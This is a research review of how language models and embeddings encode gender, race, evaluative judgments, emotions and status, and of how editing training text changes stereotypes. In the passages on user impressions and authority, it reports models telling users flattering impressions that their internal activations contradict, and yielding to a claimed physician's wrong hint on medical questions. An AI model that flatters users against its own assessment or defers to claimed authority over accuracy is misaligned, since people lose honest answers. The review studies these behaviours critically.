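The first difficulty with race is defining a direction. These studies treat gender as having two values, which gives one difference, but four racial groups have six pairwise differences, which span up to three dimensions. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) extended the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to race and religion by replacing each pair of words with a set containing one word per group, and keeping the first few principal components.

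Two recent studies suggest that language models have no compact representation of race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that cues to race and ethnicity were spread over many internal features, some of them about geography, language or culture, and that changing a small set of neurons could not fully explain or control biased behaviour. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), steering showed that racial information can affect a model's mortgage decisions, but sparse autoencoders found no feature for race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it. We can't infer from either explanation how much of the variance race accounts for.

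### Fifteen groups in three models

*Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (Sainath, 2026) reports some of the few published variance shares for gender and race together. The study covers Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained to follow instructions. Its 15 groups are men, women, White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, the eight combinations of race and gender, and "people in general".

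Sainath wrote 25 neutral sentences for each group, such as "A Black woman walks to the grocery store", and averaged each model's activations over the words of each sentence. PCA on the 375 resulting vectors gave:

| | Qwen | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 99.5% | 12.4% | 33.1% |
| Second component | 0.0% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| Three fitted directions together | 0.34% | 10.19% | 7.17% |

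The three fitted directions are for gender, race and the model's preferences between groups. In Mistral and Llama, the first component partly separates the groups, although individual sentences overlap a lot. Demographic differences therefore appear in the largest directions of these vectors. But the sentences were about everyday activities and always named a group, so the groups were unusually likely to stand out. In ordinary text, group differences would probably account for much less of the variation.

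The 0.34% figure for Qwen is hard to interpret. Qwen's first component holds 99.5% of the variance, is unrelated to the groups, and looks like the one that Delisle and Tan traced to massive activations. If the three fitted directions don't overlap with it, they hold about two thirds of the remaining 0.5%, which would make them dominant once the first component is removed. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.06 with the first component would pick up the same 0.34% from that component alone.

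To find the direction for preferences, Sainath first asked the models to choose between policy improvements that differed only in who would benefit, such as better healthcare for Black women or for White men. There were 25,200 prompts per model, covering eight policy areas, and every pair appeared in both orders. Sainath converted the choices into a utility μ for each group, using the formula

P(group *i* over group *j*) = Φ[(μᵢ − μⱼ)/√2],

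where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Qwen, Black women had a utility of 0.63 and White men −3.48, so the formula gives Black women a 99.8% chance of being chosen over White men. White men came last in all three models. Black women came first in Qwen and Llama, while in Mistral "people in general" and Black Americans were slightly ahead of them.

This order places marginalized groups above dominant ones, which a simple copy of social stereotypes would not predict. Instruction training doesn't fully explain the order either, since the models had nearly the same ranking before it, with correlations above 0.94, but weaker preferences. By the formula, the chance of choosing the top group over the bottom one rose from 58–79% before instruction training to 93% or more after it.

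Sainath suggests that the training text contains more advocacy for marginalized groups, but did not examine the text. The prompts may also have affected the ranking, because people often write about improving healthcare for Black women and rarely about improving it for White men. The ranking could therefore reflect which groups appear in sentences about policy rather than a general preference. The order stayed mostly the same when Sainath replaced the group names with descriptions, but one description of Black women mentioned "racial and gender-based barriers", which could itself have led the model to choose them.

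Sainath then fitted a linear regression to predict a group's utility from its average activation on the neutral sentences. When each group was predicted from the other 14, the regression explained 89% of the variation in utility in Qwen, 62% in Mistral and 78% in Llama. But with 15 points and thousands of coordinates, a regression can fit almost anything, and leaving out one group at a time only partly guards against this. When "Black women" is left out, "Black", "women" and "Black men" remain, so the regression may only need to detect the words in a group's name. Sainath also chose the layer with the best result in each model, which inflates the figures.

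The regression's direction was more similar to the gender direction than to the race direction:

| Cosine similarity | Qwen | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and gender | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Preferences and race | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gender and race | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Sainath compares these values with about 0.01, the average similarity between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and concludes that preferences share structure with gender but not with race. By that standard, however, the 0.22 similarity with race would be a strong link. Sainath overlooks this value in the paper's text, which gives the similarity as below 0.07. The standard is also too low, because all three directions are combinations of the same 15 group averages and so lie in a space of at most 14 dimensions, where random directions average about 0.22. The similarity with gender is roughly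 twice that, and the similarity with race is no higher than chance.

In all three models, the gap in utility between White and Black Americans is larger than the gap between men and women, so the low values don't mean that race matters little to the ranking. Sainath defined the race direction as the first principal component of the four racial groups' averages, which is the axis along which they differ most. That axis may not be the one that separates the groups the models favour from those they don't, and a single direction can miss much of what a model encodes about race.

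The effects of race and gender were also not additive. In Qwen, adding the separate utilities of "White" and "men" gives −5.23 for White men, below the actual −3.48. All 24 combinations across the three models scored higher than the sum of their separate utilities, and the excess was about twice as large for men as for women. An audit that measured the two gaps separately and added them would overestimate the gap between Black women and White men by 26–40%. The gender direction predicted the size of the excess with correlations of −0.95 to −0.97, but each correlation is based on eight points in two clusters, so it mostly reflects the difference between men and women.

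Sainath did not steer the models or delete either direction, but suggests that deleting the gender direction would partly disrupt the ranking and that deleting the race direction would not. It is still unknown whether the models' choices depend on these directions.

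## Do judgments about people form dominant directions?

Much of what people write about one another is judgment, such as whether someone is kind or cruel, clever or foolish, powerful or weak. Such judgments apply to almost everyone, and often to objects and events too. A pattern's direction becomes more dominant as more words share the pattern, so good versus bad may be more likely to form a dominant direction than a stereotype about any one group, such as a gender or race.

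Psychologists have found a few main dimensions in human judgments. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Three dimensions accounted for much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Research on emotion uses a similar trio: valence (how pleasant something is), arousal and dominance. When people judge other people, two dimensions recur: warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). The stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, applies these two dimensions to social groups. Groups that seem competent but cold tend to attract envy, while those that seem warm but incompetent tend to attract pity.

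### Twenty-eight scales in Gemma 3

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's dimensions in the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. They used 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each with ten pairs of opposites. The pairs for good–bad include "good" and "bad" as well as "great" and "awful". To get a scale's direction, they normalized the difference between the two embeddings in each pair to length 1 and averaged the ten results. A word's score on a scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the scale's direction.

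They compared the scores of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlation was between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale, which is substantial for vectors that the model looks up before it processes any context. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

The researchers then applied PCA to the table of 301 words and 28 scores. The first three components held 40–55% of the variance, compared with the 11% expected if the scales were unrelated. The first was evaluation, both in the survey and in all three sizes of Gemma 3. The third roughly matched activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. The second differed between the survey and Gemma. In the survey it separated "sword" and "army" from "lazy" and "soft", which suggests potency. In Gemma it separated "spicy", "fiery" and "charming" from "plain",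 "slow" and "base", and Kozlowski and colleagues call it "vibrancy".

Scores on two scales can be correlated because the scales' directions point partly the same way, or because the words vary so much along one component that it strongly affects both scores. Suppose embeddings have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another. Two scales with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because most of the variance in both comes from the first axis.

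Kozlowski and colleagues therefore also compared the directions themselves. Many pairs had cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. The more strongly people's ratings linked two scales, the more their directions generally overlapped, with a correlation of 0.76. So the directions for "kind" and "beautiful", for example, can overlap because people associate the two qualities, not just because the model has to fit many concepts into a limited space.

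Whitening the vectors, which removes the differences in variance between components, lowered the average correlation with people's ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the overlap between scales is part of what the words mean to people. The drop also suggests that the higher-variance components of the embeddings help encode these judgments.

### Side effects of steering

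If two directions overlap, pushing a word along one also moves it along the other. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether this affects a model's answers. They pushed a word's embedding along one scale by 35% of the embedding's length, restored its original length, and asked the model about a different scale. For example, they could push "winter" toward "beautiful" and then ask whether the model associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". They averaged the probabilities of the two answers over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of the options.

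Geometry explains some of the result. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing a word's embedding along the first by 0.35 of its length also moves it along the second by about 0.35 × 0.3, or a tenth of its length. The side effects on the answers were roughly proportional to the cosine similarity, even though the embedding then passes through every layer of the model, where so small a change could have had no effect or a different one. For the most closely aligned scales, the side effects averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters. They were smaller, but still substantial, in the models with 12 and 27 billion.

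Earlier studies had mostly attributed such side effects to chance overlaps between unrelated concepts, which would be hard to predict. Overlaps that follow meaning can be calculated before anyone steers the model, but they may be harder to remove without losing useful information. Making the directions for beauty and kindness perpendicular prevents the side effect, but also deletes an association that people have and that the model may need in order to understand them. Side effects could also arise when developers try to correct a stereotype. Steering a model to make a group seem more competent might also make the group seem better in general, or colder, depending on how the directions overlap in that model.

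The experiment changed the embeddings of single words, so it doesn't show how large the side effects would be for activations in the middle of a long text, where the surrounding words may change how the directions relate.

### Personality traits and roles

Geng and colleagues extracted 385 vectors from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct for traits that describe people. The first component explains 37% of the variance and separates traits such as knowledgeable, precise and deep from ignorant, vague and shallow. The second explains 22% and separates warm, kind and cheery from cold, cruel and grumpy. Each of the others explains less than 10%. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues also found two axes, competence and warmth, when they analysed which personality traits people thought of as similar.

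Competence may come first in the model because the researchers built each vector by averaging activations over the words of the model's responses, and a character's intelligence probably affects the wording of every sentence. The size of a character's vocabulary is one of the traits that lie most strongly along the first component.

The close match with human judgments, a correlation of 0.77 between the two tables of trait similarities, also comes partly from the prompts. To bring out a trait, the researchers used prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning", choosing the characters whom human raters had scored highest or lowest on that trait. Raters who see a character as cunning may also see him as cold, so playing him would bring both traits into the model's response and carry the human pattern into the vectors. For the 220 traits where the researchers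 could compare prompts with and without names, the correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without them. The names therefore account for some of the agreement, but much of it remains when the prompts give only the trait.

The directions also work on text the model did not write. Geng and colleagues took lines spoken by 256 fictional characters who had not appeared in the prompts, and measured how well the activations for these lines matched each trait vector. They correlated each character's 385 scores with human ratings of that character. The median correlation was 0.33, and it was positive for 95% of the characters, although the lines contained almost no trait words. The mistakes mostly involved characters whose speech differs from their personality. For example, Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and selfish, although people rate him as a warm companion.

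Roles give a different first component. Lu and colleagues computed role vectors for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three, the first component runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant lies close to the consultant end. The roles' positions on this component correlate at more than 0.92 between any two models. Later components are less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates collective beings such as "hive" and "swarm" from individuals such as "teenager", while in Gemma it separates informal roles from systematic ones. Neither warmth nor status is the first component in any of the three models, although some roles at the consultant end, such as "evaluator" and "examiner", have authority over others.

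The base version of Gemma 2 27B was trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Its role components were nearly identical to those of the assistant version, so they probably come from the original training text. However, the base model processed responses that the assistant version had written. The result therefore shows that the base model distinguishes the same roles in text, but not that it would play them in the same way.

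### Emotions

Emotion words give the most consistent results. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a PCA of 171 emotion vectors from a base Gemma model. The first component is valence, which accounts for 26.7% of the variance and runs from "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" to "terrified" and "hysterical". The second is arousal, which accounts for 13.4% and has "outraged" and "playful" at one end and "serene" and "depressed" at the other. A third component accounts for 11.6%.

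*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compares emotion vectors with numerical ratings of valence and arousal. In one early layer, an emotion's position on the first component correlated with its valence rating at 0.89, and the correlation exceeded 0.80 in most middle layers. The highest correlation between arousal and any single component was 0.54, because arousal was spread over several smaller components.

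Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found valence on the first component in Llama 3.1 8B as well. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion would be the main difference between the texts. The order of the emotions along the first three components stayed much the same from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

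### Shares of a chosen set

Most of these variance shares describe sets of vectors that researchers chose for their social or emotional content, so they don't show how much variance a judgment accounts for in ordinary text. Even the ranking within a set depends on the choice of items. Suppose a researcher uses ten scales, eight about goodness and two about strength. Scores on scales of the same kind correlate at 0.5, and scores on scales of different kinds are uncorrelated. The goodness component then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, or 45% of the total variance, and the strength component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or 15%. With two scales about goodness and eight about strength, the shares would be reversed, even with the same model. English has many words for good and bad, so almost any list of scales or traits will include many evaluative items.

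Lu and colleagues' study is a partial exception because it also covers ordinary chatbot responses, where the role components together accounted for 19.4–33.6% of the variance. But roles differ in subject matter and style as well as in character. For example, a pirate talks about ships, and an analyst uses longer words. Some of the variation in ordinary responses along these directions could therefore come from topic or vocabulary rather than from changes in the model's role.

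Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, provides better evidence about evaluation in general, though only for GloVe word embeddings. The study used 13,915 English words that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance. It is a broad list, which includes words such as "shelf" and "drawer". Plisiecki removed the top component of the vectors, kept a limited number of the largest remaining ones, and used regression to predict the ratings from them:

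| | Components kept, out of 300 | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 18 | 0.73 |
| Dominance | 54 | 0.67 |
| Arousal | 80 | 0.58 |

The 18 largest of these components thus contain much of the information about whether a word is pleasant, in a set of words not limited to people or feelings. GloVe learns only from co-occurrence counts, so the counts must contain this information. The numbers of components are not strict minimums, because the selection procedure also depended on how stable and interpretable the results were. The regression also doesn't measure the share of the vectors' variance that valence accounts for.

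None of the studies above measures how much of the variance in a language model's activations for ordinary text can be predicted from ratings of valence, warmth or competence, because they use either selected items or embeddings. An experiment to measure this would need to deal with massive activations first, then analyze the remaining variance.

### Judgments of groups

Several studies test whether models encode human stereotypes about warmth and competence, which is a separate question from how much variance those stereotypes explain. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor et al., 2024) used lists of words that psychologists had classified to build a warmth direction and a competence direction for each of twelve models, then compared the activations for 100 female and 100 male first names. Female names scored as warmer and male names as more competent in almost all of the models. The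 exceptions were GPT-Neo, where female names scored higher on both, and OLMo, where the difference in competence was not significant.

In *SCoUT* (2026), Wu, Li and Xue repeatedly asked language models which of two social groups was warmer or more competent. The 98 groups included doctors, criminals and poor White people. They fitted scores to the answers with the same kind of statistical model that Sainath used to rank demographic groups. When the prompts told the models to reason before answering, the rankings from five models agreed closely, with average rank correlations of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence.

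Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the scores from the outputs of individual attention heads in Llama 3.3 70B. The best head reached a rank correlation of 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. Both figures are probably too high, because with only 98 groups, some of the model's 5,120 heads would do well by luck. Steering provides stronger evidence. When the researchers pushed the outputs of the most predictive heads towards warmth, for instance, the model's descriptions also became warmer. The heads can therefore influence how the model writes about people, even if they account for little of the variance.

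### Impressions of the user

The scores for the 98 groups came from the models' answers. Other studies have found judgments in models' activations that don't appear in their answers, particularly judgments about the user.

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous" or "vicious and lethargic". They then gave each model its own messages and asked whether the user seemed warm or cold, or competent or incompetent. They also trained linear probes to read the same traits from the activations. Guessing would be right about half the time:

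| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| "What is your impression of me?" | 48–52% | 52–57% |
| The same question about "the author" of the text | 62–81% | 60–65% |
| Linear probe | 80–90% | 75–85% |

The models did badly on the first question because they nearly always gave the flattering answer. Versions without chatbot training were also inaccurate but did not necessarily lean positive, so the flattery may come from that training. The activations still contained the information. In 2,000 real conversations, the probes' readings of the user's first message also helped predict how good the response was and how much the model hedged.

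The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of labelled messages while the models answered without examples. A probe can also succeed just by detecting that a message sounds rude, which need not amount to an opinion about its author. Still, classifiers given only the words in each message did worse than the probes at most layers, so the activations contain more than a count of rude words.

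In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tested whether such impressions change with a user's demographic group. They found an expertise direction by subtracting the average activation for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years". Steering Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B towards expertise made their answers harder to read, and steering the other way made them simpler.

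They then asked 100 questions about each of 20 occupations and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The remark changed the expertise score more often than it changed the reading level of the answer. Gemma 2 2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, contrary to the usual stereotypes. The answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender.

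It is unclear how firm the differences by race are. Fuentes and Mueller describe them as biases in the main text, but write in the caption to the same results that they found no significant differences by gender or race. The expertise score and the reading level also have no common unit. The score directly measures one activation, while reading level depends on word and sentence length, which vary for many other reasons. A small difference could show up in the score and disappear in the noise of the reading level, even if it affected both.

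A second experiment used 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that suggested the candidate's gender and race. Steering along the expertise direction changed how often the models recommended hiring:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards expert | 74.6% | 78.4% | 98.9% |
| No push | 49.6% | 78.4% | 95.3% |
| Pushed towards novice | 24.8% | 52.7% | 41.2% |

Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, although expertise scores did. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that such a hidden difference could surface later, for example after further training or in response to a hostile prompt. That is possible, but they did not test it. In Llama, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Strong steering along a direction can evidently change a decision that the direction doesn't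 normally explain.

### Status, power and coercion

No published study seems to have tested directly whether status, power or coercion is a dominant direction in a language model's activations for ordinary text. The closest evidence comes from experiments on deference to experts. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models on medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The supposed source of the hint was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Accuracy fell from about 60% without a hint to between 15% and 34%, depending on the model, with the physician's hint. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

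For each of the four sources, the researchers averaged the change that the hint made to the activations. The first principal component explained 91.0% of the variance among the four average vectors in Gemma 2 9B and 81.9% in Qwen 3 8B. These percentages are weaker evidence of a dominant authority direction than they appear, because four vectors can differ along at most three components, so the first always explains at least a third of the variance. The physician's vector was also far from the other three, which were close together, and a single component always explains most of the variance in such an arrangement.

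The steering results count against a general authority direction. Joswin and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations for the physician's hint and the student's hint on a single question. When they added this difference to the activation for the student's hint, the model became almost as likely to give in as it was with the physician. Adding the average difference over all questions had almost no effect. They conclude that the signal is tied to the content of each question. The average may also have failed because they measured the activations late in the model, where it may already have been choosing an answer. Each difference would then mostly reflect a switch between options, such as from C to B, and these switches would cancel out in the average. A test in an earlier layer might find a general direction that this one missed.

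Models encode status in the weaker sense that a classifier can detect it. Schuster and colleagues built a status direction by contrasting words such as "superior" and "wealth" with words such as "poor" and "insignificant". In nine of their twelve models, it correctly classified 75–83% of new words as high or low in status. They did not measure how much of the variance it explained. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examines behaviour instead, and reports that models follow explicit roles such as "you are the team leader" but do not respond to indirect cues about standing the way people do. One might expect indirect cues to matter more if status were a large direction that models used widely.

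The limited evidence about power suggests that much of it overlaps with evaluation. Potency was the second component of the human ratings in Kozlowski and colleagues' study, but it wasn't among the first three components of Gemma's scores. When Plisiecki placed 27 emotions along the valence and dominance directions in GloVe, their positions on the two directions correlated at 0.96. The words at the high end of dominance included "wonderful", "fantastic" and "dedication", which suggest success more than control over others. Reichman and colleagues interpret their second component in Llama as dominance or perceived control, but fear and sadness are at one end and happiness and surprise are at the other. Apart from surprise, that order could just as well reflect how pleasant the emotions are.

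A smaller difference remained after Plisiecki removed the overlap with valence. Anger, annoyance and disgust then scored higher on dominance than fear and nervousness, which fits the idea that angry people feel more powerful than frightened ones. A test for coercion would also need to control for valence. Threats and orders are usually unpleasant, so a direction that separates them from friendly requests might reflect valence rather than power. The comparison would therefore have to include pleasant texts in which one person controls another and unpleasant texts in which nobody does.

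## Does changing the training text change what models encode about social groups?

Most studies of social patterns examine already-trained models. They can show that a model links nurses with women and that its training text does too, but not that the text caused the link. The match could, for example, come from the researchers, who know the stereotypes and may build them into the test words and prompts they write. A stronger test is to change the text, train the model again and compare the results. If everything else stays the same, any difference larger than the random variation between training runs must come from the change. The pretraining text is the natural one to change, since Gemma 2 27B had nearly the same role components before its chat training as after it.

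### Comparing decades and regions

Before researchers edited training text, they compared models trained on texts that already differed. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) used nine sets of word embeddings, each trained on American text from a different decade of the 20th century. Each occupation was scored by how much closer it was to the average female word than to the average male word. In every decade, these scores correlated with women's share of each occupation in the US census. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards neutral as women's share of the jobs rose.

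The embeddings matched stereotypes even better than they matched the census. In modern vectors trained on Google News, crowd workers' ratings of job stereotypes explained 66% of the variation in the scores, and women's share of the job (on a log scale) explained 41%. When Garg and colleagues put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significant. The embeddings seem to reflect how people write about jobs more than who holds them, although the two predictors are closely related and hard to separate.

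Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, compared places instead of decades. They trained separate word2vec embeddings on 2018 English tweets from 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, DC). Women earned less relative to men in regions where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" were more closely associated with women, and this association explained 51% of the variation in the pay gap. Across countries, the gender association of words about government explained 28% of the variation in women's political empowerment. Random sets of words never explained more than 9%.

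The 51% is probably too high, because it is the best result from 45 combinations of nine word sets and five statistics. Wealth, education or the age of Twitter users could also affect both how people write and what women earn. Word frequency is another possible cause, since it produced the apparent regional differences in anti-Black bias described in *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus*.

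Similar comparisons are becoming possible with transformers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several language models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The smaller model continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The prompt named the topic, so the example shows only that the model can produce such text. The larger model continued a neutral opening for a news item with a birth notice.

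### Removing newspaper articles

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues traced a stereotype to particular *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to measure how much more closely science words were associated with male words, and arts words with female words. The effect size is the difference between the mean associations of the science and arts words, divided by the standard deviation across all of those words, and it cannot exceed 2. It was 1.14 for GloVe embeddings of the whole corpus.

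Training new embeddings without each article in turn would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of each removal. If **w** is a word's vector, the vector without the article is approximately

**w** − H⁻¹(**g**′ − **g**),

where **g** and **g**′ are the slopes of the training loss at **w** before and after the removal, and H is the loss's curvature. For a rare word the curvature is low, so a small change in the counts can move the vector a long way.

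The researchers then tested their estimates by removing the articles with the largest estimated effects and training new embeddings. The estimates were very accurate, with an r² of at least 0.985. Removing 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the stereotype in GloVe. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1%, lowered the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, even though they had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe. The embeddings still completed analogies about as well as before. Targeted removals made a significant difference in 38 of 40 tests, compared with 2 of 36 for random removals.

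Many of the articles that strengthened the stereotype were about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries. But some of the most influential articles used only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, alongside male or female words. Such indirect associations also explain why simple counting did badly. In a second corpus, Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles that contributed most to the stereotype by a PMI-based count lowered the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the researchers' method picked.

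Removing a small number of articles can change WEAT results even if thousands of words sustain a gender direction, because WEAT measures the positions of a few words, not the size of the direction. Some of the test words, such as "astronomy" and "hers", are rare, and rarer words moved more when articles were removed. Removing a thousand articles can move "astronomy" along a gender direction without making that direction much smaller. Brunet and colleagues found that the science and arts words moved along a gender axis in the expected directions, but they did not measure how much of the variance lay along it.

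### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

Similar experiments on language models take more compute, because each one requires repeating at least part of pretraining. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, limited the compute needed by changing only the end of the training text. They took copies of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved before the last 7% of training. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining 21 billion tokens, then finished training with the text otherwise the same and in the same order. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also changed the last 21% in a separate run.

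They tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two jobs, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The test measured how often a model preferred the pronoun that fits the stereotype. Models of every size did this less often after the change, and the largest switched from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Scores also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version of it. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

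The change made almost everyone in the text "she", whatever their job, so a model could respond by using "she" more often for every job. On a test with equal numbers of jobs stereotyped as male and as female, that uniform shift would push the score towards 50%, not below it. The largest model's score fell below 50%, which suggests that its links between pronouns and particular jobs also changed. Biderman and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns.

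In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change to the early training of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They first identified jobs where a model understood WinoBias sentences with the stereotyped pronoun but misread them with the other one. They then swapped the stereotyped pronouns for the opposite ones in documents that mentioned those jobs, which changed 0.4–0.7% of the tokens in a stretch of 150 or 500 training steps.

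In both models, the gap in accuracy between the two pronouns was smaller than in models retrained on the original text. It was smaller for jobs stereotyped as male, where "he" became "she", and for jobs stereotyped as female, where "she" became "he", so a general shift towards one pronoun cannot explain both results. The tests were small, with 18 to 91 sentence pairs each, and the effects might fade over the rest of training. Still, the two pronoun experiments are good evidence that the text causes at least part of the stereotyped behaviour.

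### Balancing a whole corpus

Counterfactual data augmentation balances a corpus by swapping words that refer to a group for their counterparts. *FairLangProc* (2025) distinguishes two versions. The two-sided version keeps each original sentence and adds a swapped copy, so a corpus with "She is a nurse" also gets "He is a nurse". The one-sided version keeps only the swapped copy, which would reverse stereotypes instead of removing them if it were applied to every sentence.

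After the two-sided augmentation, swapping "he" with "she", "man" with "woman" and so on leaves a word-embedding model's M* table unchanged. The theory therefore predicts that an eigenvector with a unique eigenvalue will have either equal or opposite values for the two words in each pair. If the values are opposite, any word without a partner must have a value of zero, because the swap reverses the eigenvector's sign but leaves that word where it is. So a direction can still separate "he" from "she", but "nurse" and "engineer" will both be at zero along it. In the earlier four-word example, the eigenvalue of the stereotype axis would fall from 1.1 to about 0.7, its value without any stereotype.

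Swapping words in the training text works only for words on the swap list. If the list leaves out first names, "Mary" will become equally associated with "he" and "she" but still appear near "nurse" as often as before. The model could still have a direction that separates "Mary", "nurse" and "ballet" from "John", "engineer" and "football", even though the pronouns would no longer differ along it.

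Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested the method by training small models similar to BERT from scratch on 100 million words. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias as the average of CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet. Adding swapped sentences made the corpus 59% larger and clearly lowered the bias score. Adding the same number of duplicated sentences had only a small effect, so most of the improvement came from balance rather than repetition. Using another language model to randomly change references to gender and race throughout the corpus worked even better, perhaps because it covered more attributes and used more varied wording.

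In the same study, removing all toxic and hateful sentences, about 3% of the corpus, lowered the bias score significantly, while removing as many harmless ones did not have the same effect. But when a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely and kept their meaning, the score barely fell. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's biases. Another possibility is that the polite sentences still linked the same people with the same traits.

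### An intervention that measured geometry

The experiments on pronouns and on balanced corpora measured only the models' behavior, so they do not show whether a social direction shrank, rotated, or stayed the same while the model used it differently. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) examined the internal representations of models trained with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained with more toxic text represented toxicity with less entanglement with other features. They also produced more toxic output at first, but that output was easier to reduce after pretraining. Too much toxic text, however, could make the models harder to steer.

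These results fit the idea that training text shapes the geometry of representations, but they suggest that reducing the text about a pattern does not always make the pattern easier to control. A model that rarely sees a pattern may still represent it, entangled with other features. The study does not test whether a more frequent pattern gets a direction with a larger share of the variance, because a direction can become less entangled with other features without its share changing.

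### When models contradict their training text

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports that the associations between words and social groups in ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with further training on hospital notes, are often the opposite of those in the notes. This should not happen if text determines social associations. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the hospital notes and measured how the probabilities of words such as "refused" and "agitated" changed compared with "White male". Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction from the corpus. For example, "refused" was twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability after "Black female" than after "White male".

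Soetan concludes that the model generated most of these biases itself and did not inherit them from its training data. One of at least three other explanations is that ClinicalBERT inherited the biases from BERT, which had already learned from books and Wikipedia. The biases could come from that earlier text even if they contradict the hospital notes.

Indirect associations are another explanation. The example of "male nurse" and "female nurse" in the Google News vectors showed that a model's associations can differ from a single co-occurrence count and still reflect the text as a whole.

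The audit's method could also have produced many of the contradictions. Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's record, which the model never saw, and counted how often a word appeared anywhere in them. The model could learn only from the words near "Black" or "White" in the notes. The audit also compared race-and-gender groups such as Black women and White men, but it calculated the word rates in the notes for men and women together.

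The counts also seem to be small. The published rates are consistent with about 89,000 tokens for White patients, 13,000 for Black patients, 2,400 for Hispanic patients and 2,100 for Asian patients. By that estimate, "agitated" appeared six times in the notes about Black patients. Its rate was 4.62 per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 4.38 for White patients, and one fewer occurrence in the notes about Black patients would have made their rate the lower of the two.

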